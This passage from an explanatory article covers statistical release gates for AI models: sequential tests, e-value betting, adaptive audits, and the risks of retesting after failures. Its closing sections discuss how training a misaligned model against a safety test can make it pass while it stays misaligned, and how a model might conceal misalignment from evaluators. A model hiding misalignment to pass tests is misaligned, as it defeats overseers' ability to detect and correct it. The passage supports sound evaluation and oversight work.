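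The approximation can also be too lenient when harms are rarer. Suppose the unacceptable rate is 1.4% and the developer runs a single test of 200 prompts. A clean run passes at the 5% level under the normal calculation, but a model with that rate produces a clean run 6% of the time.

The next table compares the exact design with a single test of 1,000 responses. It assumes that the developer also stops at the 38th harmful response, because the candidate can no longer pass.

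| True harmful rate | Passes a single test of 1,000 | Passes with five looks | Average responses with five looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | about 490 |
| 3% | 94% | 92% | about 700 |
| 5% | 4.3% | 4.2% | about 750 |
| 7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | about 540 |

The looks lower a 3% candidate's chance of passing by less than two percentage points and halve the work for a 2% candidate. The saving matters most when each response is slow or expensive to produce or grade, for example when an expert has to grade it or an agent takes hours to finish a task.

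An early pass also distorts the score. A model with a true harmful rate of 3% passes at the second look 15% of the time, but only when its observed rate is 2% or less. A model card that reported the observed rate would understate the harm. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft guideline on flexible trial designs, warns of the same bias in clinical trials, because they tend to stop when the data are extreme. It asks companies to plan estimates that correct for the bias.

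### Stopping early to fail a model

Stopping early to pass a candidate increases false passes. A model that gives harmful responses 5% of the time has a 3.1% chance of finishing 1,000 responses with 37 or fewer harmful ones. The exact design passes it 4.2% of the time, because it also passes runs that met the limit at 400, 600 or 800 responses but would have missed it at the end.

Stopping an evaluation early to fail a candidate can't create a false pass, even if the candidate could still have recovered, because any series of responses that passes under a rule that allows such stops would also pass without them. The developer therefore doesn't have to plan these stops in advance or count them toward the allowed rate of false passes.

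Stopping early to fail a candidate raises the chance of a false fail, unless the candidate can no longer pass. Suppose the developer fails any candidate with 10 or more harmful responses in the first 200, a fifth of the planned test. This rule stops a model with a 7% harmful response rate about 90% of the time, but it also stops a model with a 3% rate 8% of the time. Some of the 3% models it stops would have passed the full test.

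Trial designers call this stopping for futility. Lan and DeMets discuss a method in which designers consider stopping when the chance of eventual success, given the results so far, falls below a set level. For example, a candidate with 25 harmful responses in its first 400 can realistically pass only by giving at most 12 in the next 600. Even if its true rate of harmful responses were 3%, the chance of this would be about 9%, and most developers would do better to stop and look for the cause.

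A futility rule can be binding or nonbinding. If it is binding, the designer can assume it will stop some candidates that would otherwise have falsely passed, and can relax the pass limits a little to use the error budget this frees. If someone then overrules it and lets a failing candidate continue, the false pass rate exceeds the budget. A nonbinding rule leaves the pass limits unchanged, so the false pass rate stays within the budget even if someone ignores the rule. FDA's draft generally recommends nonbinding rules because the decision to abandon a trial often depends on more than one measurement. The case for them is at least as strong at a release gate, where the developer wants the candidate to pass and will be tempted to let it continue.

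This holds only if a failure is final. Suppose a developer stops whenever the first 200 responses contain 10 or more harmful ones, calls that attempt a trial run, and restarts the five-look test on the same model with new prompts. The developer repeats this until a start has fewer than 10 harmful responses, then continues that test. A model that responds harmfully 5% of the time then passes roughly 8% of the time instead of 4.2%, even though every test that reached the second look followed the published limits.

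### The protocol, the committee and the record

The boundaries limit false passes only if the developer follows them, and the people running a test usually want it to succeed. Trials therefore also have rules about who decides what, and when.

A trial's protocol has to be complete before the trial begins. Gluud and Thorlund point out that McPherson had already asked in a 1974 note for the protocol to state the number and timing of looks. The FDA's draft adds the type of change that each look may trigger, the rule for making it, the statistical methods and the steps that protect the trial's integrity. The equivalent document for a release gate would identify the exact candidate, the source of the prompts and the grader. It would also define a harmful response, list the looks and their limits, and explain what happens if a run crashes.

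The second part is an independent data monitoring committee, a group of experts who see the results while the trial is running. FDA's draft says that people with access to these results should generally have no conflict of interest and no role in running the trial, and should come from outside the company that sponsors it. The sponsor, doctors and patients should not see results by treatment group, because this can change their behaviour. For example, patients who hear of a weak early result may drop out, and doctors may recruit different people.

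Prompts don't drop out as trial patients do, but the people running an evaluation can still react to a bad running score. They might look for software faults only when the score is poor, reconsider what counts as harmful, or find a reason to start over. To limit this, someone outside the development team could keep the running count and tell the developer only "continue", "pass" or "fail". Even these messages reveal something about the score. In the exact design, "continue" at 400 responses means the candidate has given at least 9 harmful ones. FDA's draft discusses similar leaks in trials, and one of its remedies is a rule under which a wide range of results leads to the same decision.

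The third part is a complete record. When a trial stops early, more data usually arrive while staff are still checking the results that led to the decision. In its draft, FDA asks companies to report both the analysis that stopped the trial and an analysis of all the data. Evaluations run many prompts in parallel and often grade them later, so a developer may already have 500 responses when the first 400 justify a pass. It should grade the other 100 and publish those results too. It should also publish the count at every look, including those that led to no decision. A reader who sees only "28 harmful responses in 800" can't tell whether 800 was the planned end of the test, the fourth of five looks, or the first point where the score was good enough.

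These safeguards are imperfect even in medicine. Gluud and Thorlund cite several reviews that found careless use of interim analyses and monitoring committees in many randomised trials, although both have become much more common over the past 35 years.

### Current rules for trials

FDA's current guidance on adaptive designs is the nonbinding *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, finalised in 2019. An adaptive design allows planned changes to a trial based on data accumulating in that trial, and a group sequential design is the simplest kind. FDA asks companies to control the chance of a wrong conclusion, produce reliable estimates, specify the design fully in advance and protect the integrity of the trial.

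The E20 draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which drug regulators and companies write common guidelines, would align such advice across countries. ICH's assembly endorsed the draft for public comment on 25 June 2025, and FDA then published it for comment in the United States. Existing regional guidance remains valid until ICH adopts a final version. *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the June 2026 assembly adopted an annex on good clinical practice, and does not include E20 in its list of guidelines in progress.

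The draft covers only changes that the protocol describes before the trial starts. It explicitly excludes unplanned changes, even when an independent committee proposes them after unexpected results. It doesn't prescribe particular boundaries, and it accepts methods such as error spending that allow the actual time of a look to differ from the plan, for example to fit a committee's calendar. Its principles also apply to trials that use Bayesian methods, so a company can't avoid planning its looks by arguing that the stopping rule is irrelevant to the evidence.

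Drug companies welcomed a common standard in the draft ICH E20 guideline but objected to having to justify their choice of an adaptive design. They argued that this seemed to demand more effort than justifying an ordinary trial (Eglovitch 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The objection is weaker for planned early stopping than for complicated designs. According to the draft, a carefully planned look at the data, with stopping rules fixed in advance and an independent committee, may add minimal uncertainty.

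### Where the protection ends

Every boundary described here assumes a known set of looks at one unchanging product. The calculations don't account for uncounted looks or a second test of the same candidate. If a 5% model fails under the exact design and the developer repeats the whole five-look test with fresh prompts, the chance of a false pass over the two tests rises to more than 8%.

Extending the test raises the same problem. After 1,000 responses, the spending function has used up the entire allowed error probability, so a developer who sees 39 harmful responses and adds 200 more prompts has none left for another look. The developer could have set the maximum at 1,200 from the start, with somewhat lower limits at the earlier looks, but can't make that choice after seeing the result.

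A developer who can't commit to a maximum sample size in advance needs a test that stays valid without a schedule. If a developer changes the model after a failure, the boundaries still limit the chance of a false pass for each candidate, but not for the whole series. If ten successive candidates each had a true harmful rate of 5% and were tested on fresh prompts under the exact design, at least one would falsely pass about 35% of the time.

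## Tests that stay valid whenever they are stopped

Tests that need no schedule or maximum sample size descend from a method that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945 for manufacturing quality control.

### Wald's two boundaries

Wald's sequential probability ratio test tracks the odds between two stated harmful rates after every response, as in the Bayesian comparison of 2% with 5%. After n responses, k of them harmful, the odds have moved in favour of 2% by the likelihood ratio

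L = (0.02/0.05)^k · (0.98/0.95)^(n − k).

The candidate passes if L rises to an upper boundary and fails if L falls to a lower one. Between the two, testing continues.

Wald set the boundaries at (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α), where α is the allowed chance of passing the 5% model and β the allowed chance of failing the 2% model. With α = 5% and β = 10%, they are 18 and 0.105. These formulas are approximate because L moves in jumps and usually lands a little beyond the boundary. Boundaries of 1/α = 20 and β = 0.1 are slightly stricter and guarantee that both error rates stay within their limits. A candidate with no harmful responses still passes after 97 responses. A candidate fails if it gives three harmful responses in the first 17, four in the first 47 or five in the first 78.

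A test of fixed size with the same error rates needs 311 prompts and allows 9 harmful responses.

| True harmful rate | Passes the fixed test of 311 | Passes Wald's test | Average responses in Wald's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 93% | about 215 |
| 3% | 55% | about 60% | about 285 |
| 5% | just under 5% | 4.6% | about 145 |

Wald's test takes longest when a model's rate is about 3.3%, where the evidence on average favors neither of the two stated rates, and a single test can run well past 311 responses. But Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that when the model's rate is either of those two, no test with the same error rates needs fewer responses on average.

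*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for checking whether an update has made an AI agent less reliable, uses Wald's test to tell a 90% success rate from an 80% one. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 109. The paper reports that Wald's test needs 52 on average if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. Wald's standard formulas give about 54 and 53, so the second saving looks overstated, but the test still needs only about half as many trials on average. *AgentAssay* assumes by default that the agent has not got worse, so its 5% limit applies to false alarms, and an agent that has dropped to 80% can still pass up to 10% of the time. When the test is used to decide whether to release a model, the smaller limit should apply to false passes.

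### Evidence as winnings in a fair bet

Stopping early to fail a candidate can't cause a false pass, so a developer can drop Wald's lower boundary without using any of the error budget. The remaining test is easiest to understand as gambling, an interpretation the statistician Glenn Shafer has called testing by betting.

The developer starts with one dollar and bets against the hypothesis "this model is unsafe". Before each response, they stake all their money at fixed odds. Each response multiplies the money by the same factor as the odds, 1.032 if it is harmless and 0.4 if it is harmful. For a model with a harmful rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is

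0.95 · (0.98/0.95) + 0.05 · (0.02/0.05) = 0.98 + 0.02 = 1,

so the bet is fair. The developer can expect to get rich only if the model is safer than the hypothesis claims.

The money at any point is an e-value, a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Patra and Jha also describe an e-value as the winnings in a game that is fair under that hypothesis. The outcomes are very uneven. If a model that gives harmful responses 5% of the time gives the expected 10 in 200, the developer is left with about four cents. Rare lucky runs end with much more, which brings the average up to 1.

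Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, limits how often those lucky runs occur:

P(the money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if the null hypothesis is true.

With α = 5%, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on, because no quitting rule can make a fair game profitable on average. Suppose the developer quits on reaching 20 dollars. If that happened more than 5% of the time, those cases alone would bring the average above the starting one dollar, which is impossible in a fair game. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that this protection requires neither a schedule for spending the error budget nor a sample size chosen beforehand.

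A fixed test that allows no failures needs only 59 responses, compared with 97 for the betting test, because a model that gives harmful responses 5% of the time has less than a 5% chance of giving 59 harmless ones in a row. With its 38 extra responses, the betting test can tolerate some failures. A single harmful response fails the candidate in the fixed test, but in the betting test the developer can win the lost money back.

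### Why the test also covers worse models

The null hypothesis at the gate is a rate of 5% *or more*, so a test that is fair only at 5% would not be enough. For a model with harmful rate p, the average multiplier is

(1 − p) · (0.98/0.95) + p · 0.4 = 1 − 0.63 · (p − 0.05).

Each response multiplies the developer's money by an average factor that equals 1 at p = 5% and falls as p rises. At 7% the factor is 0.987, so the developer loses more than 1% of their money per response on average. Because the bet is fair or losing at every unacceptable rate, Ville's inequality applies to all of them. With the 7% model, the developer's money ever reaches 20 dollars only about 0.3% of the time. Under the plain gate, checked after every response from the 200th onward, the same model eventually passed 24.8% of the time.

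The argument holds even if the harmful rate changes, as long as each response has at least a 5% chance of being harmful, whatever came before it.

### Choosing and changing the bet

The developer chooses the 2% in the example. This choice affects how quickly good models pass, but not the limit on false passes. The table shows four possible bets, all with a target of 20 dollars.

| Harmful rate the developer bets on | Responses needed if none is harmful | Model with a 2% rate | Model with a 3% rate |
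|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | passes 30% of the time | passes 17% of the time |
| 1% | 73 | about 365 on average | half never pass |
| 2% | 97 | about 250 on average | about 1,130 on average |
| 3% | 144 | about 295 on average | about 615 on average |

Betting on 0% reproduces the fixed test of 59 responses, since the first harmful response leaves the developer with nothing. With a bet on 3%, a very good model needs about 50 more responses and a borderline one needs about 500 fewer.

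A developer who doesn't know which rate to bet on can learn it from the results as they come in. According to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026), a tester may change their bets opportunistically, as long as they place each bet before seeing its result and stake only what the earlier bets have left them. After 200 disappointing responses, a developer may therefore switch from 2% to 3% from the next response onwards, but may not recalculate the first 200 as if they had bet on 3% from the start.

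*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) automates this in a study of whether language models can work out what context-dependent words refer to. Its test sets the bet on each new batch of answers using the success rate in earlier batches, and keeps the bet at least one percentage point away from the null hypothesis. If a configuration's results are inconclusive, the experimenters can extend its test later without raising the rate of false findings.

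Losing the bet is not evidence that the model is unsafe. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) notes that a low betting score may only mean that the tester should try a different bet next time. For example, a model with a harmful rate of 4% is acceptable under the gate, but a developer who bets on 2% will usually lose money on it, and the model has only about a 26% chance of ever passing.

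### Reruns of the same candidate

Suppose a candidate gives 6 harmful responses in its first run of 200 prompts. The developer's dollar has become $1.71, which is far too little to pass. The developer runs the evaluation again on 200 fresh prompts and gets 3 harmful responses, which alone would turn $1 into $29. The developer may multiply 1.71 by 29 to get 50, and the candidate passes.

Multiplying the e-values of the two runs, E₁ and E₂, is valid even though a poor result prompted the second run. The second run is a new series of bets on new responses, so for an unsafe model the average of E₂ is at most 1 whatever happened in the first. The decision to rerun depends only on past results, so it does not change this. The average of E₁ · E₂ is therefore at most the average of E₁, which is at most 1. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) contrasts this with p-values,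 which lose their validity when the tester decides adaptively when to stop. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, call the freedom to rerun optional continuation.

The test stays valid only if every run goes into the product. Leaving out a bad run amounts to starting again with a new dollar, which gives an unsafe model another chance of up to 5% to pass, just as restarting the odds does. Only a new candidate model justifies a new dollar, and the series of candidates then needs its own error budget.

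Pilot runs can be left out of the evidence if the developer labels them as pilots before seeing the results. Labeling a run as a pilot after it has gone badly amounts to discarding a bad result. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) uses pilot runs to choose the design of a comparison between models but never multiplies them into the evidence.

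Each run must also use fresh prompts, because reruns on a fixed set repeat any luck in the choice of prompts. If 5% of all possible prompts always draw a harmful response from a model and the rest never do, a random set of 200 contains 6 or fewer prompts that draw one 12% of the time. Every run on such a set returns at least 1.71 dollars for each dollar staked, so six runs turn one dollar into at least 25. A developer who has already made several runs on the same prompts can average their e-values instead of multiplying them, provided the number of runs was fixed beforehand. The average is an e-value however closely the runs depend on each other, and for six runs at 1.71 it is 1.71.

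### How the bets relate to adaptive trials

Clinical statisticians have had their own way of changing a test partway through for more than 30 years. In an adaptive design, they calculate at an interim look the planned test's remaining chance of a false finding, given the data so far. They may then replace the rest of the trial with any other test whose chance of a false finding is no higher. Brannath and Fischer call this remaining chance the conditional error function.

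Suppose the gate is a single test that allows 38 harmful responses in 1,000, and halfway through, the candidate has given 15 in 500. A model that responds harmfully 5% of the time (a 5% model) would give at most 23 more in the second half, and so stay within the limit, about 39% of the time. The developer can replace the remaining 500 prompts with any new test that a 5% model passes at most 39% of the time. For example, the new test could require 19 harmless responses in a row, which a 5% model gives 38% of the time. The developer has to choose the new test before seeing any of its responses and accept a failure on it as final.

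Brannath and Fischer prove that this method and betting are formally the same. Dividing the conditional error by the error budget gives an e-value, 0.39/0.05 or about 8 dollars in the example, and every test built from successive e-values is an adaptive design. The same holds for designs with more than two stages. The two traditions have different goals, however. Trial designers want to use the whole error budget, so the bettor ends with either 20 dollars or nothing. Such a test detects more, but once it has failed there is nothing left to stake, which is why a developer who misses a planned limit by one response can't add more prompts. An e-value test usually ends with some money left, so the developer can continue at any time, but part of the error budget goes unused.

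At the 5% gate, a test that stays valid whenever it is stopped is moderately less likely to pass a good candidate. A developer who bets on 3% and stops at 1,000 responses passes a 3% candidate about 85% of the time, compared with 92% for the exact design with five planned looks and 94% for a single test of 1,000. For a very good candidate, looking after every response makes up for this by shortening the test. A 2% candidate needs about 250 responses with the bet on 2%, compared with about 490 under the five planned looks.

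Brannath and Fischer note that a tester may also choose the significance level after seeing the e-value. A result of 11 dollars would then count as a pass at the 10% level. The guarantee is then weaker than a fixed limit on the rate of false passes. It limits only the average loss from false passes, where the loss is proportional to the strictness of the level claimed, so a developer who may pick any level can pass more than 5% of unsafe models. A release gate should fix in advance the amount needed to pass.

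### Audits that choose their prompts as they go

Auditors who look for a model's weaknesses don't draw prompts at random. They follow up whatever has gone wrong so far, so their results can't be used to estimate an average harmful rate. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such an audit can establish. They define a failure mode as a group making up at least a set share of all inputs, 5% in their experiments, on which the model's average score falls below a threshold. The audit then tests two opposed hypotheses:

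- The developer's hypothesis is that the model has no failure mode.
- The auditor's hypothesis is that their search will end up on a failure mode within a stated budget of observations.

At each step the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it and bets that the model will do worse than the threshold. If the auditor's money reaches 20 dollars, the auditor rejects the developer's hypothesis and the model fails. Against a threshold of 85% correct, an auditor who bets that the model is right 50% of the time multiplies their money by 3.3 with each wrong answer, so three wrong answers in a row are enough to fail it.

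A second bet, against the auditor's hypothesis, starts only when the budget has run out. It bets that the groups the auditor selects meet the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can do better than chance before then, because an auditor who has found nothing so far may still find something at the next step. If the second bet reaches 20 dollars before the first does, the model passes the audit.

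Zhou and colleagues tested this on 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. They simulated models with chemistry weaknesses of different sizes, plus one with no weakness, and ran each audit 100 times with at most 250 observations. The automated auditor retrained a small prediction model after every answer to predict where the next errors would be. Its best version learned both where to look and how large a failure rate to bet on, and spread its bets over many possible starting points in case it needed time to find the weakness. An auditor that knew the weakness from the start needed 15 to 25 observations.

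The second experiment used a real system that extracts information on patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human reviewers had checked 2,268 of its answers in 28 categories and agreed with 88% overall, but with only 58% in the worst category. Eleven categories fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor saw only the text, not the accuracy of each category, yet it sampled the less accurate categories more often (the correlation between accuracy and sampling frequency was −0.84).

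Passing such an audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Simple strategies, such as sampling evenly from known groups, often passed models that did have a weakness. The mathematics is still correct, because both hypotheses are false when a model has a failure mode that this auditor isn't going to find. The 5% limit covers wrong conclusions about the two hypotheses, not the release of a flawed model after a weak audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows the absence of failure modes only if the auditor is certain to find any that exist and the budget grows without limit. If the auditor also writes the test cases, the result applies only to the kinds of cases it tends to write.

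### Intervals that hold at every look

Other evaluators want to estimate a model's score and stop when the interval around the estimate is narrow enough. They can use the same bets, starting with a separate dollar against each possible value of the score. The interval consists of the values whose dollar has not yet grown to $20. It excludes the true score only if that score's dollar reaches $20, and the chance that this ever happens during the evaluation is at most 5%. Statisticians call the resulting series of intervals a confidence sequence.

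An ordinary interval is not guaranteed to stay valid when the results decide the stopping point. *CELEUS* (2026) demonstrates this with Cer-Eval, an earlier method that groups the questions using the same data it later analyses. On simulated data, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% interval missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% to 3.0% for the methods built on bets.

*CELEUS* also reduces the number of answers that need grading. A smaller model of 7 to 8 billion parameters predicts which questions the larger model will get wrong. The evaluator grades more of the questions where that prediction seems least reliable, then corrects for the uneven sampling. To reach an interval 5 percentage points wide, the method needed 3,156 graded answers on a sentiment test, compared with 6,889 for plain betting. It needed 3,242 compared with 8,144 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 5,840 compared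 with 15,336 on a news classification test. The larger model still has to answer every question in the pool.

Those pools held between 68,000 and 128,000 questions. Public sets of harmful prompts hold a few hundred, which is too few for this method. *CELEUS* widens its interval to allow for chance in the choice of the pool, by an amount that depends only on the pool's size. For 200 prompts the allowance is 10.5 percentage points on either side. Even if a model gave no harmful responses, the pool would need at least 877 prompts for the upper end of the interval to fall below 5%. The direct bet on 2% against 5% needs 97 prompts, because it uses the fact that counts of rare events vary little.

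*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) used the past results of other models to choose the most informative questions for a new one. On some of the paper's synthetic datasets, picking questions uniformly at random did better. When a question is unlikely to be selected, its answer carries a large weight, and the evaluator has to bet cautiously to avoid losing everything on one such answer.

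### What the guarantee assumes

Ville's inequality protects a test against errors caused by choosing when to stop, but not against bad data, which can easily distort the result when the test can stop after 97 responses.

The prompts must come in random order. If a test set starts with 100 prompts on a subject that the model handles perfectly, the model passes at the 97th, however it would have done on the rest. Pilditch notes that Inspect, the software AISI's stopping tool was written for, can shuffle the prompts but doesn't by default. The model must also stay the same throughout the test. A developer can guarantee this more easily than an outsider who tests through a company's online service.

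A test that bets on single responses can pass an unsafe model too often if the responses are not independent. Suppose a test set has ten near-identical prompts per template, and a model always gives harmful responses to 5% of templates and never to the others. A test that goes through one template at a time can reach the 97 harmless responses needed to pass on only ten templates, and this model gets through ten templates without harm 60% of the time. The developer can avoid this problem by betting on independent units. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), a test of whether AI models understand financial price charts, bets on the average score for a whole episode of related questions, not on single answers. For the gate, the developer can multiply their money by 1.032 − 0.632y after each template, where y is the share of its responses that were harmful. The bet and its guarantee are the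 same as before, but a model that gives no harmful responses now needs 97 templates to pass.

The bet concerns the harmful rate on the prompts that the developer samples, which may differ from what users ask. Suppose a model is harmful on 10% of prompts about one subject and 1% of all others. If that subject makes up a fifth of the test prompts but half of what users ask, the harmful rate is 2.8% in the test, so the model will eventually pass, but 5.5% in real use. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes the mix of prompts that matters from the mix that the evaluator samples. The simplest solution is to sample prompts in their real proportions. Otherwise, the evaluator can weight each response by its subject's share of real prompts divided by its share of test prompts, which is 2.5 for the subject in this example, but large weights make the test slower.

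Hait also calculates that keeping a separate interval for each of ten equally important groups of prompts, then combining them, gives an interval at least 3.2 times as wide as one from pooled data. Reaching a decision then takes roughly ten times as many responses. A gate that only requires the model to pass under each of several mixes of prompts needs fewer responses, because each test can allow the full 5% error rate. A model that is unacceptable on one mix can pass the gate only if it passes the test on that mix.

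If a grader labels one in five harmful responses as harmless, a model that responds harmfully 5% of the time appears to do so only 4% of the time. Its chance of ever reaching 20 dollars then rises from 5% to 26%, and more testing makes this worse. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight ways of judging harmfulness to the same model outputs. The choice of judge and cutoff changed the measured success rate of attacks, and in one comparison it changed which model looked safer. The experiment covered only two models, two attacks and one set of prompts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more broadly that such rates often can't support conclusions about which system is safer.

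A developer who knows how much the grader misses can allow for it. If the grader catches at least 80% of harmful responses, an unacceptable model shows a measured rate of at least 4%, so the developer bets against 4% instead of 5%. A candidate with no flagged responses then needs 146 responses instead of 97. For graders that give scores instead of verdicts, *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* compares each new score with a pool of wrong answers that had received high scores, and counts it as evidence only to the extent that it stands out from them. In tests on programming tasks, this method released wrong answers less often than rules that stopped when the scores looked confident or stable.

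Any test needs a large sample for rare harms, and the betting test needs an even larger one. Ruling out a harmful rate of 0.1% by betting on 0.05% takes about 5,990 responses, none of them harmful, twice the 2,995 that Kaur's fixed test needs.

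## Changing the model and testing again

When a candidate fails the release gate, the developer often changes the model and submits the new version. The evidence for the new version has to start again from nothing, and how much a later pass is worth depends on what the developer did between the two attempts. There are three main options:

- redrawing, in which the developer discards the candidate and trains another, using nothing from the test except the fact that it failed (for example, with a new random seed or the next method on a list written beforehand);
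- repairing, in which the developer reads the harmful responses and changes the model to prevent them, for example by adding training data on the subjects where it failed;
- training on the test, in which the developer feeds the test prompts or the grader's verdicts into training, which then pushes the model directly towards a pass.

### Redrawing compared with training on the test

Alignment researchers have debated since 2025 how much safer redrawing is than training on the test. Suppose 10% of the candidates produced by a developer's list of training methods are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals the developer intends. A test passes 90% of aligned candidates and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model would make it pass while leaving it misaligned.

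Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models are aligned and 900 are misaligned, and 90 models in each group pass the evaluation. A developer who discards each model that fails and draws another until one passes will end up with an aligned model half the time.

Training on the test will probably do worse. If the developer penalizes the model for failing, training can change it only as much as it needs to pass. In a misaligned model, that change may only hide the problem. In the worst case every candidate passes, so a pass is no evidence of alignment, and the chance that the model is aligned stays at the 10% base rate. Unlike the 50% figure, which is arithmetic, the 10% figure is a guess about how training behaves.

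Redrawing avoids this because it doesn't change the mix of candidates, so the test still catches 90% of the misaligned ones. Some researchers conclude that developers should use misalignment tests to accept or reject finished models and never train models to pass them.

### How the risk grows with each attempt

The 50% figure applies to a candidate that has passed. How often the developer will release a misaligned model also depends on the number of attempts.

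Let b be the share of candidates that are aligned, s the probability that an aligned candidate passes and f the probability that a misaligned one passes. One attempt releases an aligned model with probability b·s and a misaligned one with probability (1 − b)·f. The worth of a pass is the share of passes that are aligned:

P(aligned | pass) = b·s / [b·s + (1 − b)·f] = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%.

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. But a second attempt takes place only if the first fails, a third only if the first two fail, and so on, and each attempt that takes place adds another 9% chance of releasing a misaligned model. If F is the probability that an attempt fails, here 82%, the total over k attempts is

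P(misaligned release) = (1 − b)·f · (1 + F + F² + … + F^(k−1)) = 0.5 · (1 − 0.82^k).

| Attempts allowed | Releases a misaligned model | Releases an aligned model | Releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 82.0% |
| 2 | 16.4% | 16.4% | 67.2% |
| 5 | 31.5% | 31.5% | 37.1% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 43.1% | 13.7% |
| No limit | 50% | 50% | 0% |

*Outcomes when the developer redraws after each failure and releases the first candidate that passes.*

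Someone deciding whether to release a candidate that has already passed should use the worth of a pass. If the draws are independent, four earlier failures don't make the fifth candidate any worse. The chance of a bad release is more useful to someone who sets the rules before testing starts, such as a regulator choosing how many attempts to allow. Ten developers with one attempt each will release 0.9 misaligned models on average, and with five attempts each they will release 3.1.

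A developer who weighs the gains from aligned releases against the harm from misaligned ones has no reason to limit the number of attempts. The odds that a passing model is aligned are the same on every attempt, so if the first pass wouldn't justify release, no later pass would either. A limit makes sense when the harm falls on people who don't share the gains, or when the total risk has to stay below some level regardless of the gains.

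The same thing happens at the strict gate, which allows 4 harmful responses in 200. Suppose one candidate in ten has a harmful rate of 2% and the other nine have a rate of exactly 5%. The gate passes 62.9% of the good candidates and 2.6% of the bad ones, so on any attempt, a candidate that passes has a 73% chance of being good. The chance of releasing a bad candidate is 2.4% with one attempt, 10% with up to five and 16% with up to ten.

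*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) separates the same two quantities for a developer who screens many versions at once. In one example, a training run produces 500 checkpoints (saved versions of the model), of which 10 meet the release standard. Each checkpoint takes 12 tests. A test wrongly passes a flawed checkpoint 30% of the time and wrongly fails a good one 5% of the time, and the tests tend to make the same mistakes. If a checkpoint must pass all 12, 93.7% of those that pass are good, and the developer can expect 0.4 false releases. If 11 passes are enough, 79.2% are good, and the expected number of false releases rises to 2.3. Screening 1,000 checkpoints of the same quality would leave both percentages unchanged but double the expected number of false releases.

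### When the candidates share their faults

The formula for the value of a pass assumes that each candidate is an independent draw. In practice, the same people train all the candidates, mostly on the same data and with similar ideas. Critics of the argument for redrawing object that most of these ideas will work if alignment is easy, and almost none will if it is hard. A failure is then evidence that the ideas are bad, which lowers the odds that any later candidate is aligned.

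The size of this effect depends on how much the candidates have in common. The table compares three cases in which 10% of candidates are aligned on average and the test has the same error rates as before. In the middle case, the developer's methods are equally likely to be good, producing aligned models 19% of the time, or poor, producing them 1% of the time.

| How candidates are related | Pass on attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 5 | Attempt 10 |
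|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Methods are good (19%) or poor (1%) | 50% | 48% | 40% | 28% |
| Either all candidates are aligned or none are | 50% | 10% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

*Chance that a candidate is aligned if it is the first to pass, by the attempt on which it passes.*

In the last case, a developer with five attempts releases a misaligned model 37% of the time and an aligned one 10% of the time. A pass on the fifth attempt is almost no evidence of alignment, because an aligned candidate would almost certainly have passed earlier. Anyone judging a passing candidate therefore needs to know how many earlier candidates failed, unless there is good reason to think the draws were independent.

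Defenders of changing a model and testing it again accept that this helps only if some of the developer's ideas work and others don't. Even if alignment is easy, they doubt that every idea would work, so testing would still remove some bad candidates. If alignment is hard, a run of failures is useful when the developer treats it as a reason to stop.

### When good candidates are rare

Another objection is that the example is too optimistic. If 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned candidates are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 2 to 99, or about 2%.

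One reply is to combine several tests. If each of seven independent tests doubles the odds that a model is aligned, passing all seven multiplies those odds by 128, and the passing model is then more likely aligned than not. But if 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones pass each test, only 48% of aligned models pass all seven, and the developer would need about 118 candidates for each one that passes.

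Tests of the same property are rarely independent, however, because similar tests often miss the same flaws. Pollanen calculates how many tests a developer needs when 1,000 flawed candidates compete with 10 good ones and the developer wants 99% of passing candidates to be good. The tests have the same error rates as in the checkpoint example, and a candidate must pass them all. If the tests are independent, the developer needs eight, and 66% of the good candidates pass. If the hidden scores behind the pass or fail results have a correlation of 0.3, the developer needs 74 tests, and 30% of the good candidates pass. At a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs 5,182 tests, and under 10% pass.

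The 500-checkpoint example also depends on its assumed correlation of 0.2. If the correlation is really 0.4, the share of passing checkpoints that are good falls from 93.7% to 61.6%, and the expected number of false releases rises from 0.4 to 4.3. These figures come from a mathematical model, not measurements of real release tests. To measure the correlation, a developer needs candidates already known to be good or flawed. Identifying them is feasible for common harms, which a large sample can reveal, but very hard for misalignment that a model might conceal.

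### Whether training on the test can be worthwhile

A reply to the argument for redrawing, also from 2025, rejects the sharp line between using a test for training and using it for validation (checking the finished model). Developers choose new ideas based on how earlier ones scored, rather than drawing at random from a fixed list, and this is a slower way of optimising for the test. The usual training data and objectives also already overlap with most safety tests, so there is no untouched set of candidates to draw from.

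The reply uses the same rule for updating odds and adds the effect of the training method:

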